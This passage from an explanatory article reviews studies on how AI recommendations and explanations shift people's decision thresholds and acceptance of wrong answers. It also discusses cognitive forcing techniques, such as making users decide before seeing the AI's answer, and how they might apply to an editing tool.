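A lower threshold means that a person says yes more readily. People who saw recommendations had lower thresholds than people without AI help, even when they could also explore alternative interpretations, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as those without help, although they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

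Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. It is not necessarily harmful, because participants were very cautious to begin with and miss fewer themes with a lower threshold. It would be more worrying in a criminal investigation, where a false match could lead to a false accusation.

The three experiments asked participants about houses, incomes or words, but never to work out what the model responded to. If someone were testing a smile classifier, a similar system could show her faces that support her hypothesis beside faces that contradict it. She would still need to check whether the system had found the most revealing exceptions.

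### Making people think before they see the answer

Researchers have also tried to reduce over-acceptance by making people think before they see an AI's recommendation, a technique called cognitive forcing. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions, in which participants had to make their own decision first, wait before seeing the recommendation, or ask for it. Miller reports that the three versions slightly reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations but did not significantly improve their overall performance. Participants also liked these versions least.

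In 2022, Gajos and Mamykina gave people an explanation without a recommendation. According to Kornowicz, this led to better decisions and more learning. In the house-price experiment, the group that saw only the evidence for the AI's prediction had no such advantage. Le and colleagues suggest that the explanations in that experiment were harder to connect with an answer.

An editing tool could use the first version of cognitive forcing by hiding the new score until users have entered a prediction and judged whether the edit is clean. This would slow them down, though, and the trials by Buçinca and colleagues suggest that they might turn the feature off if they could.
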